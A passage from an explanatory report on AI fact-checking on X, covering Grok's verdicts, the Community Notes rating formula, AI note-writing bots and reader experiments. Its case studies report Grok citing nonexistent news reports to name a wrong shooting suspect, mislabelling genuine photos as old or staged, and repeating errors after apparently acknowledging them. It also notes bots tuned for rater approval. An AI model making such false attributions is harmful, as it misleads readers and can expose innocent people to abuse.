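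Results for breaking news are probably worse than these averages. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes people using Grok to check a flood of AI-generated footage and recycled war images. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Cameron Martel, a marketing researcher who studies warning labels, says that language models have no existing body of information about events still unfolding. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against relying on one answer about a fast-moving story.

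### How raters decide whether a note appears

Community Notes began in 2021 as a way for users to correct posts themselves. A contributor writes a short note, usually with links, and marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide, so X's program looks for notes that people like even though they usually disagree. It estimates each rating as

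μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The program works out the rater's position fᵤ from past ratings, without any information about anyone's politics. However, Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative values correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. The note's position fₙ measures how much it appeals to one side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

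Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left-leaning) or +1. If everyone rates a note helpful, the program can fit the ratings with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0. If only the left-leaning raters rate a note helpful, iₙ = 0 and fₙ = −0.5 fit the ratings, because 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) is 1 and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) is 0. The second note's score stays at 0 even if left-leaning raters outnumber the others three to one, making 75% of the ratings favourable.

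The real program also pulls every score towards zero, so a note with few ratings cannot score high enough to be shown. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. Most notes never get a decision and stay in the "needs more ratings" category. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show a note.

X also never shows notes that support a post, however highly raters score them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and X displayed none of them, although raters marked them helpful more often than they did critical notes (60.6% of ratings compared with 50.0%). A true rumour that many people doubt therefore can't get a visible note confirming it.

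### Grok usually answers before a note appears

Few of the posts that people ask Grok about carry a visible Community Note. In the 2025 study, contributors had written a note on 4.9% of the 69,157 posts. In the 2026 study, where every request was for verification, contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, but X displayed one on only 3.3% of the posts in that study.

Notes also come late. In the 2025 data, the first note that raters found helpful came a median of 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of those cases somebody had already asked Grok. Of the 968 posts with a visible note in the 2026 data, only 55 displayed it before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. *Needs More Ratings* cites earlier research in which notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

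Bobek and colleagues found that, in spring 2025, posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to receive a note, after controlling for features such as popularity and topic. X has since started using questions to Grok to decide which posts to offer to the bots that write notes, so the two systems are no longer separate.

### How a bot drafts a note

X has allowed AI-written notes since September 2025. Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a bot that works in six steps and published its code.

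1. X gives the bot a list of posts that enough users have flagged as possibly misleading.
2. Grok searches the web and X for evidence, using the post's text, date and pictures. The prompt asks for sources from across the political spectrum.
3. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decides whether to write anything. It declined 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.
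4. The same model writes a short note with links.
5. Programs check the length and the links. A model supplied by X predicts whether raters will think that the note addresses the claim without giving an opinion.
6. X puts the note, labelled as AI-written, in front of human raters, who treat it like any other.

The bot thus abstains on more than a third of the posts it receives, mostly because it sees no need for a note.

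A new bot must first pass a test that checks 50 notes for working links, abusive language and predicted helpfulness. X then sets the bot's daily limit on notes based on its hit rate, (H − N) ÷ (H + N + U), where H is the number of its recent notes that raters found helpful, N the number they rejected and U the number still undecided. A bot with 25 helpful, 5 rejected and 70 undecided notes has a hit rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day. With 15 helpful, 5 rejected and 80 undecided notes, the rate is 10% and the limit is 50.

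*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest bot, which X's own team runs. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on notes that people found helpful, then write up to three drafts each. Other models reject weak drafts, and one of them compares screenshots of the post and the linked pages to check that a source shows what the note says about a picture. After publication, another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

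Apart from the check on sources, nearly every part of this process is designed to win raters' approval. This keeps people in control of what X shows, and it probably discourages sarcasm and speculation. But if raters tend to like a certain kind of mistake, the bot will learn to make it.

### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

Li and Bakker ran their bot from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 bots wrote 31,464. Purnell wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes prescriptive rules on content moderation, and presents the success of Community Notes as a reason not to regulate such systems. The study's counts come from public data that anyone can check.

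| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: X showed the note | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: raters rejected it | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Purnell: X showed the note | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell: raters rejected it | 2.3% | 4.1% |

AI notes did worse than human notes in the first study and twice as well as human notes in the second. The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. Purnell's human notes cover any post that a contributor chose to write about, including many cryptocurrency scams, while the bots receive posts that users have already flagged. On flagged posts, the human notes in Li and Bakker's data also did twice as well as the average human note.

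The 8.9% is also too low for a fair comparison. In Purnell's data, 17.6% of the human notes mark a post as not misleading, which X cannot show and the bots cannot write. Among the human notes that X could have shown, the rate is 35,118 out of about 323,000, or 10.9%.

Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. A bot has to wait for users to flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, which lowers the AI notes' scores. The researchers therefore looked at individual ratings from 42,521 raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

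In a second check, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes passed the threshold for display, but that difference could be due to chance. When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. Raters therefore find the AI notes at least as acceptable as the human ones, but the margin is small and depends on who is rating.

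Purnell prefers another measure, the share of decided notes that raters found helpful. It is 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. But this measure leaves out the four in five AI notes that had no decision, and a bot can raise its score by deleting notes with poor early ratings.

Raters in both studies were more likely to praise AI notes for good sources and less likely to call them biased or speculative. The most common complaint in Purnell's data was that an AI note was not needed, and Li and Bakker found that this often happened when their bot treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The bot's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

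### Who writes the visible notes

The share of the programme's notes written by AI has grown quickly. In late 2025, an analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight bots wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator found that eight bots wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, X's own bot alone wrote 52% of visible notes and 41% of all proposed notes, according to Miller and colleagues.

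Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shows how much people value them. Miller and colleagues argue that the bots add to human work instead of replacing it. They found that 42% of posts with a visible note have only AI notes, which they think shows that people saw no reason to write an alternative. But perhaps nobody else looked at those posts, or potential writers gave up because a bot had already written a note.

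Their own numbers give some reason to doubt the argument. The daily number of visible notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, from an index of 100 to 186. If X's bot still wrote 52% of them in September 2026, everyone else wrote about 89, fewer than the 100 visible a year earlier, when bots wrote almost none. This estimate is rough because the 52% share comes from a different month. Human contributors were still proposing as many notes as before in early 2026, so some of the decline may come from raters turning to AI notes first.

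X is also trying collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and contributors then rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies these notes.

### Helpful notes and true notes

None of these studies of AI notes checked whether the notes were accurate. A rater may mark a note helpful after reading its sources, or because it seems clear and fair. Agreement between opposing camps removes some bias, but both camps can share a false belief. X also doesn't show a correct note if the camps fail to agree on it. Mantzarlis reports one case in which users subverted the rating process.

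The best evidence on accuracy concerns human notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study from before AI writers in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines, a subject with good public sources, were entirely accurate. For AI notes, the closest evidence is the reasons raters select when they mark a note "not helpful". In Purnell's data, 31.9% of these ratings on AI notes called the note incorrect, compared with 31.6% for human notes. Li and Bakker found no significant difference either. Some of these raters will be wrong themselves, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of accuracy.

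Comparing Grok's verdicts with Community Notes doesn't settle how accurate the verdicts are. Glauser reports that Grok and Perplexity called true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Wack and Warren's figures imply a similar share for Grok, about 19% of the posts with a visible note on which it gave a firm verdict. Some of these verdicts don't contradict the notes. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the visible notes on posts Grok had called true dealt with context, framing, outdated information or minor details and did not dispute the central claim.

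The comparison is also becoming less informative. Wack and Warren's data are from early 2026, when bots still wrote a minority of the visible notes. A bot that drafts its notes with Grok now writes more than half of them. A note that agrees with Grok's answer about a post may look like a separate check even though related models produced both, possibly from the same search results.

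## How readers and fact-checkers respond to AI verdicts

A verdict can help or mislead only the readers who believe it. Community Notes raters volunteered to judge corrections, so their ratings are a poor guide to how ordinary readers react. Experiments are a better guide because researchers can compare what people believe with and without a verdict.

### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in December 2024) reports an early experiment on how people respond to AI fact-checks. In it, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. In each group, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer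 under every headline, some could click to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5, which had no web search, whether each headline was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Its 90% score on false headlines is less impressive than it sounds, because it called only three of the 40 headlines true.

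DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. People who always saw ChatGPT's answers scored 4.5 percentage points lower than those who saw only headlines. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9, so the answers may have made no difference, but they clearly did not help much.

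Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point loss (4/20 × 12.75 + 2/20 × 9.12). ChatGPT correctly called the other 18 false headlines false, but this did not make up for the loss. Because each figure comes from so few headlines, another set might have given quite different results.

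Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but this does not show that readers prefer human authors. Those fact-checks were always right, and the researchers did not tell participants that a person had written them. They also collected this group's data in 2024, a year after the rest, so the comparison is not properly randomised.

When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who opened an answer were about 29 points more likely than those who did not to believe the false headlines ChatGPT had correctly refuted. The answers probably did not cause this. People may have opened them mainly for headlines they already believed, and then ignored the correction. Users who tag Grok also choose when to ask, so an experiment that shows everyone a verdict may overestimate how much those users change their minds.

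### Newer models and wrong verdicts

The 2023 result is weak evidence about current chatbots because GPT-3.5 gave so few useful verdicts on true headlines. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with live web search. The chatbot had to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", then explain the verdict in under 300 words and cite at least three sources. Its different versions correctly labelled 85% to 91% of the false headlines and 80% to 91% of the true ones.

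The 705 participants, all American adults, rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after asking a chatbot about each one. In the first experiment they used two chatbots, one restricted to left-leaning news sites and the other to right-leaning ones. In the second they chose one of the two. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
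|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly refuting a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrongly supporting a false headline had less than half that effect. The absolute value of Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two sets of ratings overlap completely and 1 when they do not overlap at all, was about 0.4 for wrong refutations and below 0.2 for wrong supports. Several recent models err mainly by refuting true claims, the mistake that affected these readers' trust most.

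The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot. Some participants may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it, which would make all the figures in the table somewhat too large. This effect would less easily explain the difference between the two kinds of wrong verdict.

Readers could learn to discount a chatbot that is often wrong, but only if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of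 the time and the unreliable one 48%. The researchers conclude that a good record gave no advantage when participants had no feedback.

The questions were mostly about physics and probability. In a trial run, students choosing between two options answered only 47% correctly, which is no better than guessing. People who ask about a new rumour often cannot judge the answer either, and they may never find out whether the rumour was true.

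### When the verdict is "unsure"

Readers' beliefs can change even when a model abstains. In the 2023 experiment, an unsure answer made people more likely to believe a false headline. In the experiments with GPT-5.1, a verdict of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines. In the first of these, it also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63, about two thirds of the effect of a wrong refutation, but in the second, trust in true headlines rose slightly. Not all of these changes were statistically significant.

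The wording may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about it, which a reader could take as mild encouragement to believe it. The GPT-5.1 bot searched the web and then put "Unverifiable" at the top of its answer, which suggests that it had looked for evidence and found none. Readers may treat that as a sign that the story is false, although for an hour-old rumour it often means only that no reporter has confirmed it yet.

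### Reasons, evidence and stated certainty

Giving reasons for a verdict might help readers notice when it is wrong. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people in *Show me the evidence*. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checks, along with a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the model's certainty or doubt, and the third got no explanation. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

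Participants used the AI verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants who read about the model's doubts used 32% of the wrong verdicts, while those who got no explanation used 36%, but with about 70 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

The stated certainty affected people's decisions: people used 63% of the verdicts that the model gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. Relying on it did not help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was no more common on right verdicts than on wrong ones. Xu's tests on conflicting evidence showed that language models can be almost as confident on wrong verdicts as on right ones, so a percentage beside a chatbot's answer could mislead people in the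 same way.

Access to the evidence probably helped more than the explanations did. Most participants opened both documents for every claim, and they named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. But 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one, which suggests that an explanation partly replaces reading the source. The documents were one click away in the same window, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed the links in an AI answer.

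### Whose bot it is

Professional fact-checks usually make the beliefs of both Democrats and Republicans more accurate. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested whether verdicts from the bots on X do the same. The verdicts made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

Glauser describes a study led by Cameron Martel in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% among more than 14,000 people. The labels appeared only on false headlines. Rand, one of the Grok study's three researchers, wrote that beliefs moved in the direction of the fact-check, which makes them more accurate only when the verdict is right.

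Republican and Democratic participants responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok was also highly polarised, and Republicans were 59% more likely to use it, so they were presumably more receptive to its verdicts. Rand described a trend towards political groups relying on different AI systems to judge claims.

The experiments that He and colleagues ran with GPT-5.1 suggest that politics matters less. Participants saw the kind of outlets each bot used, such as The Guardian or Fox News, rather than a left or right label, and most guessed the bot's leaning correctly. A politically distant bot was less effective only when it confirmed a true headline that was also distant from the participant's views, and only in the first experiment.

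These bots were new to everyone, whereas Grok has a well-known owner and a public reputation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that reputation alone can change how people respond. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made its corrections less persuasive. A politician could therefore weaken a chatbot's corrections among supporters by calling it biased, whether or not it is.

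AI in general may be less partisan than any one company's chatbot. For *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed of posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels presented as AI fact-checks reduced engagement with the false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. Across all types of label, the share of misleading posts that people reacted to, reposted or commented on fell by only 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%.

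### Stated trust and changed beliefs

In surveys, people express little trust in chatbots. A fifth of people worldwide said they trust answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust news in general, according to Press Gazette's coverage of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. In Britain the figure for chatbots was 6%. The Pew Research Center found that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true. Yet experiments show that a few sentences from a chatbot can change what people believe.

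Surveys and experiments can give different results partly because they measure different things. Survey respondents are asked about chatbots in general and may think of mistakes they have heard about. Participants in an experiment see a specific answer with reasons and sources, on a subject most of them know little about, and their attitudes to the source then seem to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written messages about policies moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Martel's warning labels likewise reduced the sharing of false headlines by more than 16% among people who said they distrusted fact-checkers.

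A reader can also reasonably distrust a source and still change their mind because of it. Suppose a system is right 67% of the time, on true and false claims alike. After it judges a claim false, the odds that the claim is true should fall to about half their earlier value (0.33 ÷ 0.67). The table shows the same calculation for a system that is right 97% of the time.

| Belief in the claim before | After a refutation by the 67% system | After a refutation by the 97% system |
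|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

Even the weaker system's verdict should substantially change an undecided reader's belief about a rumour, although few people would call a source trustworthy if it is wrong one time in three.

The two accuracy levels come from *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026). Participants were given a false claim that a drop in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low, followed by an automated correction. People whose views on gun control fitted the claim still believed it more strongly, but this pattern was weaker when the researchers described the checker as 97% accurate instead of 67%. Amaddio and colleagues describe this as bias from prior beliefs. But the table shows that people who reason perfectly would produce the same pattern, since the gap between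 a believer and a sceptic is 55 points after a refutation by the weaker system and about 10 after one by the stronger system. Participants may still have been biased, but a larger effect of prior beliefs with the less accurate checker does not prove it.

Trust probably matters more for whether people ask a chatbot at all than for how they use its verdicts, but most experiments do not let participants choose whether to ask. Among people who use one, trust only moderately predicts behaviour. In the study by Warren and colleagues, stated trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI's verdicts (a correlation of 0.425). The paper also reports negative correlations within all three groups. These cannot be right if the overall correlation is positive and the groups were similar, so one set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

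In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many respondents said that they verify AI answers, especially on health and politics. The low click rates in experiments suggest that people do so less often than they think.

### What fact-checkers expect

Professional fact-checkers see both the appeal and the risk of automated verdicts. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them, from organisations working in 41 countries. Many already used AI to transcribe and summarise material, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. Several found Community Notes useful as an early sign of which claims were spreading, and one called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They complained that notes appear too late, that nobody knows who writes them, and that some countries rarely see any.

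Many participants thought AI could write notes faster and combine competing drafts, so that readers would at least get some context. They did not want it to publish without human review. They worried about invented sources, confident prose that hides mistakes, and models that miss local politics and language. One participant said such systems are built in one part of the world and then used everywhere.

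The participants favoured dividing the work, and Bozkurt and colleagues propose a system for doing so. AI would sort incoming claims and help with drafts, volunteers would handle simple cases such as old pictures presented as new, and professionals would investigate contested or dangerous claims. The plan depends on the AI recognising which claims are hard, and the tests of abstention suggest that models do this badly. A rumour that the AI wrongly classified as simple might never reach a professional.

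The interviews have two limitations. The researchers held them between May and September 2025, just as X was starting to allow AI-written notes, so the participants were mostly predicting problems rather than reporting them. The participants also had a professional stake in the question, since platforms have presented Community Notes as a replacement for their work, and Meta has dropped its American fact-checking partners. Still, their worry about confident mistakes fits the experiments, in which readers often followed wrong verdicts.

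### Do the verdicts help on balance?

Based on the first GPT-5.1 experiment, if a model judges a share p of true headlines correctly and refutes the rest, readers' trust in those headlines changes by roughly 0.93p − 0.96(1 − p) on average. Trust therefore rises if the model is right more than about 51% of the time. For trust in false headlines to fall on average, the model has to be right only about 37% of the time. In the second experiment, the thresholds are 48% and 24%. Most current models do better than this on claims that somebody has already settled, so their verdicts on such claims probably make readers' beliefs more accurate on average.

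Errors still remove much of the benefit. At GPT-5.4 Pro's 78% accuracy on true numerical claims, the average gain in trust would be 0.51, compared with 0.93 for a model that was always right. Even with an average gain, people who come to doubt a true report are worse off, because they get nothing from the corrections other people received. Wrongly doubting a safety warning may also do more harm than debunking several hoaxes prevents.

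The estimate is also least reliable for new rumours. He and colleagues used headlines from the previous six months, took the false ones from fact-checking sites, and told the bots to cite such sites where possible. A bot asked about a story that broke an hour ago has no fact-check to cite. In 2023, GPT-3.5 similarly had no reports to consult. It was unsure about most true headlines, and its answers did not help readers tell true from false.

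## What wrong verdicts do: documented cases and the arithmetic of scale

GPT-5.4 Pro's error rates on numerical claims would make its refutations much less reliable where false claims are rare. In a hypothetical example with assumed round numbers, a system judges 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false. It refutes 80% of the false claims and wrongly refutes 10% of the true ones. It labels 1,350 claims "refuted", but only 400 of these (30%) are false. If half of the 10,000 claims were false, 89% of the same system's refutations would be right.

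| | 5% of claims false | 50% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims refuted | 400 of 500 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| True claims refuted | 950 of 9,500 | 500 of 5,000 |
| Share of "refuted" verdicts that are right | 30% | 89% |
| Share of "supported" verdicts that are right | 99% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The share of a system's refutations that are correct is pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)w), where p is the share of claims that are false, t is the share of false claims the system refutes and w is the share of true claims it wrongly refutes. At the rates assumed here (t = 80% and w = 10%), most refutations are correct only if more than one claim in nine is false. If 5% of claims are false, w would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for nine in ten refutations to be correct.

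Balanced test sets such as VeriTaS resemble the right-hand column. Researchers balance them because a test with only a few false claims would measure t badly. But readers who take the 89% as the system's general reliability will trust its refutations far too much when false claims are rare. Accuracy does not reveal the problem either, because it is higher in the left-hand column, where most refutations are wrong.

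A platform that ran a model over every post would probably be closer to the left-hand column, where about 1% of "supported" verdicts are wrong. The doubtful posts people ask Grok about are closer to the right-hand column, where 18% are wrong. A person who asks about a doubtful post therefore has more reason to worry about a false confirmation than the platform does.

### The man in Toronto

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Posts on X soon named the killer as Michael Mallinson, supposedly a Democrat from Utah, and users asked Grok whether this was true. According to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025), Grok named Mallinson as the alleged suspect and cited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported it. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker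 who was in Toronto at the time.

In CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk*, Mallinson says he learned about the rumour when his daughter phoned in a panic and begged him to delete his social media accounts. One stranger called him a "savage", and his daughter received messages wishing him lifelong pain. Deleting the accounts cut him off from friends he had made through a charity for people with a form of arthritis, so he had to tell people one by one that he was not the killer. A day later, his picture was still appearing beside the false posts.

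Grok did not start the rumour. PolitiFact's *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) cites a New York Times finding that it may have come from an X account posing as a Fox broadcaster. One post naming Mallinson had more than 992,000 views. He would probably have received abuse without any chatbot, and nobody can say how much Grok added. However, Grok did attribute the story to three news organisations when answering people who had doubted it enough to ask.

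The correct verdict at the time was "unverified", because the authorities still had not released any suspect's name by late afternoon on 11 September. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect before the real one became known. Grok eventually posted a reply acknowledging the mistake, but by then other users were spreading the wrong person's name and image.

Chatbots also made the opposite error about the same event. When people posted a genuine video of the shooting, Grok's account called it a comic edit and added, "No actual harm; he's fine and active as ever". CBS News found a dozen cases from the day after Kirk's death in which Grok described him as alive. Perplexity's bot did the same at least once, and the company later removed it from X. Google's AI summary wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest, an error that had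 disappeared by the next morning.

### Genuine photographs called old or staged

When a chatbot wrongly refutes a photograph, it typically answers a user's question about where the picture comes from by confidently placing it in another country and an earlier year. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes the case of a picture taken in Gaza City on 2 August 2025 by Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the French news agency AFP. It shows Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, whose weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to 9 kilograms. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a Yemeni child photographed in 2018.

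Users shared the answer widely and accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. Grok had already placed another of al-Qattaa's photographs in Yemen in 2016, which led people to accuse the newspaper Libération of manipulation for printing it. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, found the same wrong place and year attached to pictures Jehad Alshrafi had taken in Gaza that July. The German broadcaster DW investigated a fourth case, a picture of a girl in Gaza whom Grok had described as a Yazidi from Iraq. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, led DW to the Associated Press, whose photographer had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July.

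When users challenged Grok about the picture of Mariam Dawwas, it eventually gave an answer acknowledging the error, but the next day it again placed the picture in Yemen. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining a mistake to a chatbot does not change its training data, so the next person may get the old answer. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that was trained partly on AFP's articles, also placed the picture in Yemen.

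In December 2025, a shooting at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people. Grok's errors afterwards affected a rescuer and a survivor. The rescuer, Ahmed al Ahmed, had wrestled a gun from one of the attackers. According to a Gizmodo report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, a user asked Grok for the story behind a video of this. Grok answered that the video seemed to show a man climbing a palm tree in a car park and might be staged. It also misidentified al Ahmed in a picture as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas.

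AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) describes how people circulated a genuine photograph of an injured survivor and called him a "crisis actor", someone paid to pretend to be a victim. As proof, they shared an answer from Grok that labelled the photograph staged or fake. Others then used Google's image generator to make a picture of someone painting fake blood on his face. AFP does not report that Grok corrected its verdict on the photograph. Grok did correct another verdict, in which it had mistaken footage of the attack for footage of a cyclone, but only after a user pressed it to look again.

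In July 2026, the office of US senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph of him with his wife in a rehabilitation centre. He had been out of sight for weeks after a fall, and the picture was meant to end speculation that he was in critical condition. Grok called it "the exact same one" as a picture from his recovery in April 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no trace of the picture online before its release, and two experts in digital forensics saw no sign that AI had generated it. The newspaper in McConnell's hand also matched the Washington Post's sports page for that day. One of the experts cautioned that nobody can be certain when a photograph that has travelled online was taken. The evidence in this case is therefore strong but circumstantial, whereas AFP and the Associated Press know when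 their own photographers took the Gaza pictures.

### Two errors about one fire

In March 2026, a large fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. An X user posted a video of the fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, which was plausible because the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok, when asked about the video, confirmed the false location. When another user asked whether a photograph of the Glasgow fire was real, Grok repeatedly answered that it was AI-generated.

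The first answer wrongly supported a claim and the second wrongly refuted one, and a reader who believed either would have concluded that the picture did not show a fire in Glasgow. Full Fact settled the matter by matching the video to one that the BBC had also used and by finding the street where the photograph was taken. Grok later produced an apology for misidentifying the video. Full Fact does not mention anyone harmed by these answers.

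*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026), by ASL19, an organisation that works on Iranians' access to information, found similar mistakes in answers about the Iran war itself. Grok gave wrong times and places for footage and confused real pictures with AI-made ones. Its answers also varied with the language of the question, so two people who asked about the same explosion in different languages could come away with opposite beliefs.

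### The altered dinner photograph

The clearest recent case of a model wrongly supporting a rumour caused little harm. On 24 September 2026, Donald Trump gave a state dinner at the White House for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The next morning, a picture spread on X in which Elon Musk, who owns X, appeared to balance cutlery on his finger during the toast. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked Grok whether the picture was real. Grok wrongly said it was, though it described the room, the date and the guests correctly.

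Novak then asked what Musk was doing, why he was holding his cutlery that way, and once more whether the picture was real. Grok described a casual gesture and ended with "there's no indication it's AI-generated or manipulated". The original, by the Getty photographer Kevin Dietsch, was available online and does not show that gesture. ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised the altered version as fake, and Gemini pointed to the warped fork and spoon. Microsoft's Copilot said there was not enough evidence to decide. When Novak wrote, no Community Note marked the picture as fake, and he reports no correction by Grok.

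Grok seems to have relied on the parts of the picture that matched the news. The dinner, the guests and the room were real, and only Musk's hands and a few faces had changed. The error made Musk look foolish, which counts against the simple explanation that Grok's errors serve its owner.

Most of these cases involve pictures, but PHEMEPlus and VitaminC supply evidence as text. A model that compares two sentences almost perfectly may still be unable to tell when or where someone took a photograph. Only the accusation against Mallinson was a text rumour that a model could have checked against the news reports it cited.

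### Who pays for each kind of error

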